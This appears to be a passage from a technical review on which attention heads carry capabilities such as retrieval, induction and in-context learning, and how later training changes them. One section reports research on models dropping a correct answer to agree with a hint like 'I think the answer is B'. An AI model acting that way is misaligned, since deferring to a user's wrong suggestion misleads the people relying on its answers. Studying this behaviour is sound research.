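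Some newer hybrid architectures replace most attention layers with layers that carry a running summary of the text forward instead of looking back at every token. Retrieval in these models seems to depend heavily on the attention that remains. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, switched off the attention in three hybrid models, and the models could no longer retrieve anything from the text. Keeping 15% of the attention heads was enough for near-perfect retrieval and preserved 84% of the performance on MMLU.

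*Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) built a hybrid from Llama-3.2-1B by keeping the 20 heads that mattered most for retrieval and converting the other 492 into summary-carrying units. In the new model, 11 of the 20 heads were critical for retrieval, compared with 5 of the 492 units, so retrieval is easy to localise in a hybrid, perhaps easier than in an ordinary transformer. For other capabilities, a search of only the attention heads could miss most of the components that matter.

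### Holding one capability out

The claim about unseen capabilities is easy to test in models that already have the capability. Researchers would first find the heads for every capability but one by ablation, leaving out universal heads. They would then write down which heads the missing capability should depend on. For physics, Zhao and colleagues' view predicts the heads for mathematics and science. Only then would they search for physics heads directly, and remove the predicted heads, the directly found heads and random heads from the same layers, with equal numbers in each set. If $D$ is the loss in the physics score, the success of the prediction is

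$$T = \frac{D_{\text{predicted}} - D_{\text{random}}}{D_{\text{direct}} - D_{\text{random}}}$$

A value of 1 means that the predicted heads matter as much as those found directly, and 0 means they matter no more than random ones.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the heads that Bair and colleagues found with Arithmetic have a $T$ of about 0.9 on GSM8K, and the heads found with GSM8K do about as well on Arithmetic. These results give an idea of what a good score looks like, but Arithmetic and GSM8K test the same capability, and predicting physics from mathematics and science should be harder. Repeating the test with each capability held out in turn would show whether a high score was luck.

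The second stage would tune the same three sets of heads on a small amount of physics data. A restricted edit, such as one gate per head, would be most informative, because a flexible edit can work at almost any head.

If the model lacks a capability, removing heads before training would show nothing about it. Researchers could instead record which heads they expect the capability to depend on, train the whole model until it acquires the capability, and then remove those heads to test the prediction.

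## Does knowing the heads explain how a capability arose?

Llama-3.1-8B needs heads L16H21 and L15H13 to fetch the numbers in a mathematics problem, but this is a fact about the finished model. To explain how the model learned arithmetic, one would have to know which training data and steps produced the two heads, and what the model would have learned if those had been different. Probing or ablating the finished model can't show this.

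Which head learns a feature may be a matter of chance. In Nguyen, Bair and Kolter's toy model of conflicting tasks, small random starting values determine which head learns each feature, so another training run could learn the same features in different heads.

Researchers know more about how in-context learning arose than about how any other capability did. A model learns in context when it picks up a task from the prompt without any change to its weights. Given "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Italy:", for example, a model will usually continue with "Rome" without being told to name capitals. Several groups have tracked the relevant heads during training, and a few have altered the training to see what would happen.

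### Induction heads

An induction head continues a sequence that has occurred before. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Green" and reaches "Mrs" again, the head attends to the earlier "Green" and makes it more likely as the next word. This takes two heads in different layers. The first copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of "Green" records that "Mrs" came before it. The second, the induction head itself, uses that record to attend from the new "Mrs" to "Green", which it copies as its prediction. This mechanism works for any tokens, so researchers test for it with repeated random sequences.

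Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads, including those that match similar rather than identical tokens, are responsible for most in-context learning in large models. They measured in-context learning broadly, as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this advantage rose abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and then stayed level. (An advantage of 0.4 nats means the model gives the right token about 1.5 times the probability.) Induction heads formed in the same short period. One-layer models, which can't use two heads in sequence, developed no induction heads and little in-context learning.

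Something else could have caused both changes. As Olsson and colleagues point out, this may be the time when a model learns to combine its layers in general, which would make induction heads possible along with other mechanisms. They therefore changed the architecture so that induction heads could form more easily. In the altered models, each position's key $k_j$, which a head compares with its query, was mixed with the previous position's key:

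$$k_j' = s_h k_j + (1 - s_h)\, k_{j-1}$$

Here $s_h$ is a trained number between 0 and 1 for each head. With this change, a single head can perform induction on its own. One-layer models with the change did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than they did without it. This is the right kind of evidence for a claim about origins, because it shows what happens under different conditions. But the change helps any mechanism that uses the previous token, not just induction heads.

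Removing the induction heads from small models without feed-forward blocks eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on their largest models, and they describe their evidence for those models as mainly correlational.

### Function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output summarises the task, such as "give the capital". To find them, they gave a model ten worked examples with the answers shuffled, so that the examples no longer showed what the task was. They then replaced one head's output $o_h$ with its average over correct examples, $\bar{o}_h$, and measured how much the probability of the right answer $y$ rose:

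$$\text{score}_h = P(y \mid \text{shuffled examples},\ o_h = \bar{o}_h) - P(y \mid \text{shuffled examples})$$

They did this in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and selected the top 2% of heads by function-vector score and the top 2% by induction score. In seven of the models, no head was in both groups. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, function-vector heads typically scored higher for induction than 90 to 95% of all heads.

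This correlation had misled earlier ablation studies. Yin and Steinhardt measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. Removing the top induction heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads. But when they spared the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads in models with more than a billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially. The gap between these two effects grew with model size, and in the smallest model the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

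The results were different on the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, which is how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones. In the larger models, removing induction heads reduced this advantage more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as the models grew. Much of the disagreement about which heads drive in-context learning therefore comes from using that term for two capabilities.

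Yin and Steinhardt also looked at eight checkpoints from the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Accuracy on the tasks began to rise when the induction heads appeared and continued to rise throughout training. Many function-vector heads had first scored highly for induction, and their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head.

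A search of the finished model would miss this history, because it would identify the function-vector heads, which had barely begun to form when accuracy started to improve. Still, the order of events doesn't show that the model needed induction heads to develop function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that it did, but note that some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. They also consider another explanation, that induction heads continue to perform induction but acquire other functions, so their attention fits the induction test less well. They suggest removing induction heads during training to test these explanations.

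### Heads that match by meaning

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) found heads that fit neither description neatly. They studied how three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters learn arbitrary labels. A prompt might list complaints labelled "bar" and pleasant remarks labelled "foo", followed by a new complaint. In Qwen3-4B, about 20 heads in the middle layers copy the class of each sentence to the label that follows it. About 90 later heads then attend to labels whose stored class matches the new sentence, and copy those labels to the end of the prompt.

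These later heads work like induction heads, except that they match the class of a sentence instead of a particular token. They are close to the heads that match similar tokens, which Olsson and colleagues also counted as induction heads. The usual test for induction heads would probably miss many of them, because it uses random tokens, which have no class to match. In Llama-3.2-3B, the heads that scored highest on that test suppressed the class-matching heads, and removing 16 of them raised the model's preference for the right label by about one nat. Whether induction heads drive in-context learning therefore depends partly on which heads count as induction heads.

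In checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, these parts form in a fixed order. The model first learns to copy a label that has already been repeated. It then learns to suppress copying when no label has been repeated, and after that the heads begin to match by class. The version with 1 billion parameters never developed the matching heads or learned the task. Gao and Gao argue that the parts had to form in this order, since a model can't suppress copying before it can copy. Their argument offers a reason for the order but doesn't show which data led the larger model to develop the matching heads.

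The 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 have the same number of layers, and their five strongest matching heads are in the same five positions. Gao and Gao can't tell whether this comes from the models' starting weights, the order of the training data or something about the task. So even when heads appear in the same positions across models, several explanations of how they arose remain possible.

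### Adding copied sequences to the training data

If induction heads produce few-shot learning, training that encourages them should produce better few-shot learners. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this by training models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters from scratch. Some models were trained only on natural text. Others were also trained on short snippets in which 20 random tokens appeared twice, with the order kept, reversed or a mixture of the two. At the start of training, a snippet preceded half of the natural examples, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. Models of the same size used the same amount of computing power, so the snippets replaced some natural text.

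At the two smaller sizes, the snippets had the intended effect on induction heads, which appeared two or three layers earlier in the network and were slightly more numerous. But the models did not become consistently better at learning from examples. On 14 standard benchmarks, the models' average scores were all between about 22 and 24%, so low that the models were probably guessing on many questions. On 19 simpler tests, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the models trained with snippets did about as well as those trained on natural text alone.

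The model with 1 billion parameters did clearly better on the simpler tests when trained on natural text alone than when trained with snippets. But the version trained on natural text alone also had more induction heads, 12 compared with 6 in the best of the models trained with snippets, and its strongest heads had higher induction scores. Sabry and Belz say that the snippets reliably increased induction activity, but they didn't at this size. The result is therefore compatible with the view that induction heads help. The evidence against that view comes from the two smaller sizes, where induction activity rose but test scores did not.

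They also removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer and, as a control, the same number of random heads. The loss from removing induction heads was largest in the models trained on natural text alone, at every size. They conclude that these models rely on a few critical induction heads, while the snippets produce heads that can replace one another. But subtracting the effect of removing random heads changes the picture. The table shows the extra loss from removing induction heads, as a percentage of each model's intact score on the simpler tests:

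| Parameters | Natural text only | Copies in the same order | Copies in reverse | Both kinds of copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | 39.6 | 12.2 | 10.6 | 19.2 |
| 0.5 billion | 10.4 | 14.1 | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| 1 billion | 15.5 | 11.9 | 13.6 | 4.7 |

At 0.5 billion parameters, two of the models trained with snippets depend on induction heads more than the model trained on natural text does. The largest figure is also doubtful, because removing random heads raised that model's score by 17%. But removing induction heads did more harm than removing random ones at every size, however the researchers had trained the model.

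The loss of natural text also complicates the comparison. Training with snippets raised the smallest model's perplexity on natural text from 21.8 to about 26, and the largest model's from 14.1 to 14.9. Sabry and Belz acknowledge that extra induction heads may have helped with few-shot learning while the loss of natural text hurt it by a similar amount. Their experiment shows that producing more induction heads doesn't guarantee better few-shot learning, but the heads may still contribute to it.

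### Reasoning heads that appear after further training

Most of a model's capabilities also depend on the training that follows its initial training on text. Developers fine-tune the model on sample responses, then often use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for right answers. Park and colleagues found that fine-tuning on worked reasoning added many heads to the circuit for mathematics, while reinforcement learning added few.

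Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also differ in when they add heads. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, about half of the heads added by fine-tuning were in the circuit within the first 100 steps, and most of the additions remained to the end. During reinforcement learning, heads kept entering and leaving the circuit, and the number of new ones rose and fell with the model's reward. Park and colleagues interpret this as a search that tests heads and keeps the useful ones. This is plausible, but the number of new heads could also track the reward because a model that writes different solutions uses different heads. Moreover, in Llama-3.2-1B, reinforcement learning added many heads from step 500 onwards, much as fine-tuning had.

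The definition of a new head is a bigger problem. Park and colleagues call a head emergent if it belongs to the tuned model's circuit but not to the base model's. However, they traced the two circuits on different kinds of text. For the base model they used openings in its own style, such as "To solve this problem, we'll", and for the tuned model they used openings such as "Okay, so I have this problem". A head they call emergent could therefore have been present in the base model all along but had little effect on the first kind of text.

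Their ablations give some reason to suspect this. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the reasoning of the larger model DeepSeek-R1, removing emergent heads lowered the score on AMC, a school mathematics competition, from 66.2% to 59.0%. Removing heads that belonged only to the base model's circuit lowered it more, to 53.0%. If the circuits had accurately identified the heads each model uses, removing those heads should have had little effect on the tuned model. In a model they fine-tuned themselves, removing about ten emergent heads brought scores close to zero on many tests. But removing universal heads can have an equally drastic effect, so this doesn't show that the emergent heads were specific to reasoning.

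*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports how much of a circuit survives further training. The base model's circuit had 297 heads, about half of the total. After reinforcement learning, 68% of them were still in the circuit, compared with 52% after fine-tuning. Random circuits of the same sizes would contain 51% and 46% of the original heads, respectively, so on this evidence fine-tuning preserved the original selection only slightly better than chance. This does not establish that fine-tuning rebuilt the circuit, because Nam and colleagues got quite different sets of heads from repeated searches of a single model. Interpreting the 52% requires knowing how much two searches of the *base* model would overlap.

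### Whether tuning creates circuits or strengthens them

Other studies suggest that tuning mostly builds on mechanisms a model already has. Prakash and colleagues reported in 2024 that fine-tuning a model to keep track of things mentioned in a text mainly strengthened an existing mechanism. Jain and colleagues reached a related conclusion that year. Constructive Circuit Amplification later applied this idea by training components that already favoured right answers. Park and colleagues suggest that their results differ because of the task and the kind of training.

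The most detailed evidence from 2026 concerns an unwelcome behaviour in which models give up a right answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, for instance by adding "I think the answer is B". In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) reset the output of eight heads to what it would have been without the hint. In three models, this restored 69 to 92% of the right answers that hints had changed, while resetting random heads restored at most 8%.

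Most base models often follow a user's hints when tested in plain text, which suggests that the tendency to agree with the user exists before developers turn them into assistants. In the chat format that assistants use, base models seem largely free of the problem because most of them can hardly answer questions in that format. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 general examples of an assistant's replies, none of which contained a hint. In chat format, the model then followed hints at least as often as a version tuned on 939,000 examples. Resetting eight heads that they had found in Meta's own chat version of the model reversed 54 to 73% of the changed answers.

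The heads therefore already existed, and a little training in a new format was enough for the model to use them in that format. Some of them might have counted as emergent by the standard of Park and colleagues, because comparing a base model with a tuned model in a format that only one of them handles well can make existing heads appear new.

Gupta and colleagues then asked where training had made the difference. When they copied the base model's query and output weights for these heads into the tuned model, it followed hints about as often as before. They also compared two models, each before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning, which generally made hints more effective. In each pair, they replaced one version's attention patterns with the other's in six middle layers, all below the heads that attend to the hinted answer. This moved the effect of a hint 61 to 73% of the way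 to the other version's level. In one pair, some random sets of layers did just as well, but only when they included the layer containing the main head that passes the hint on.

This is a clear case of later training changing a behaviour somewhere other than in the heads it depends on. A developer who searched the weights of the eight heads for the effect of reinforcement learning would have missed it. The experiments mostly used multiple-choice questions, and the attention swaps covered only two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

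In-context learning gives a similar result. Gao and Gao took 189 heads identified in the base version of Qwen3-4B and tested them in the version tuned to follow instructions. Here the labels were ordinary words such as "animal" and "food", and the researchers sometimes swapped them to distinguish between what the model learned from the examples and what it already knew about the words. The contribution from the examples grew from 2.9 nats in the base model to 7.3 in the tuned one. With only the 189 heads left on at the end of the prompt, the tuned model kept 79% of this contribution, while with a random set of the same size it kept none. Tuning had mostly increased the output of an existing circuit, though the other 21% must come from elsewhere.

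Both cases involve reading something from the prompt and copying it, which base models do constantly. Long chains of mathematical reasoning may be different, and the question is still open for them. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) recounts that some researchers find reinforcement learning helps a model succeed within a few attempts but doesn't extend the range of problems it can solve in many attempts. Others find that longer training does uncover new strategies. With an ordinary model, it is hard to know whether a strategy was absent beforehand, rare, or copied from the original training data. The paper avoids this problem by training a transformer from scratch on chains of simple rewriting steps, then using reinforcement learning on a task that requires planning with those steps. Because the researchers control everything the model has seen, they can classify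 each strategy exactly.

### Joining a history of heads to changes in the data

Defenders of localisation can reply that finding the heads is only the first step. Researchers can then follow those heads through training, alter the training data and see whether the heads and the capability change together. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, did this for induction heads in four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters.

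Their method estimates the effect of a single training example $z$ on a single head. Let $f$ be a measure of how well the head does its job, and $\ell(z)$ the model's error on the example. The influence of the example is

$$I(z) = -\nabla \ell(z)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla f$$

where the gradients cover only that head's weights. The matrix $H$ describes how the error curves as those weights change, and so converts the example's gradient into an estimate of how far the weights would move. The result approximates how $f$ would change if the example had slightly more weight in training. LESS compares gradients in a similar way, but for the whole model's error on a task.

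The researchers then retrained the models through the period in which induction heads form. Skipping the most influential examples, at most a tenth of the total, delayed the heads or held them back, and repeating those examples made the heads form sooner. Skipping or repeating random examples had almost no effect. The influential examples were highly repetitive and included web-style markup, mathematical typesetting code and a meaningless string of letters repeated over and over. Examples that mattered for one induction head also mattered for the others, so they seem to promote the mechanism in general rather than a head in a particular position.

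This is a causal account, and it also shows that without the influential examples, the model would have developed induction heads later, and they would have become about equally strong. The heads kept developing even when the researchers skipped 95% of the examples during part of this period. A few examples thus affect how quickly the heads develop, but repetition throughout the training data is what causes them to develop at all.

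The link between the heads and the capability is weaker. The improvement in in-context learning shifted earlier or later along with the formation of the heads. Chen and colleagues call this direct causal evidence that the two are connected, although they concede that a hidden common cause remains possible. Repetitive text could teach a model several ways to use earlier parts of a document, and induction heads are only one of them. Yin and Steinhardt's ablations make this a serious possibility, because in models with fewer than 160 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the advantage in predicting late tokens no more than removing random heads did. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training a model on the repetitive examples while keeping its induction heads switched off.

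Chen and colleagues also generated artificial training data from the patterns in the influential examples, and this raised induction scores at all four sizes. Sabry and Belz got no consistent benefit from encouraging induction heads, perhaps because they measured in-context learning differently. They used tasks with worked examples, whereas Chen and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones. Yin and Steinhardt had already found that induction heads matter more for this late-token advantage than for tasks with worked examples.

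The best example of a capability whose origin has been explained comes from a much smaller model. In the Qwen3 models that Gao and Gao studied, a signal acts as a gate on the heads that match by class. Until some label has appeared twice, these heads attend mostly to the start of the prompt and copy nothing useful. Gao and Gao also trained six transformers with 3.4 million parameters each on an artificial version of the task. These models learned to store and match labels, but none developed a gate.

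Gao and Gao reasoned that a gate is useful only if copying a label is sometimes a mistake. Labels in the artificial data were always consistent, so copying was never a mistake. They then changed the data so that the answer was unpredictable whenever no label had been repeated. Four of five new models learned the task, and all four developed a gate. These four gave the right label an advantage of about 9 nats when labels repeated and only about 2 when they did not, whereas the earlier models showed no such difference.

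Here the researchers can say which property of the data produced the mechanism, and what the model does without it. They think large language models have a gate for the same reason, since in ordinary text a word that has appeared once is weak evidence of a rule. Testing this would require retraining a large model on altered text. Nobody has yet explained the number-fetching heads in Llama-3.1-8B this way, although they are among the best-understood heads in any model of that size.
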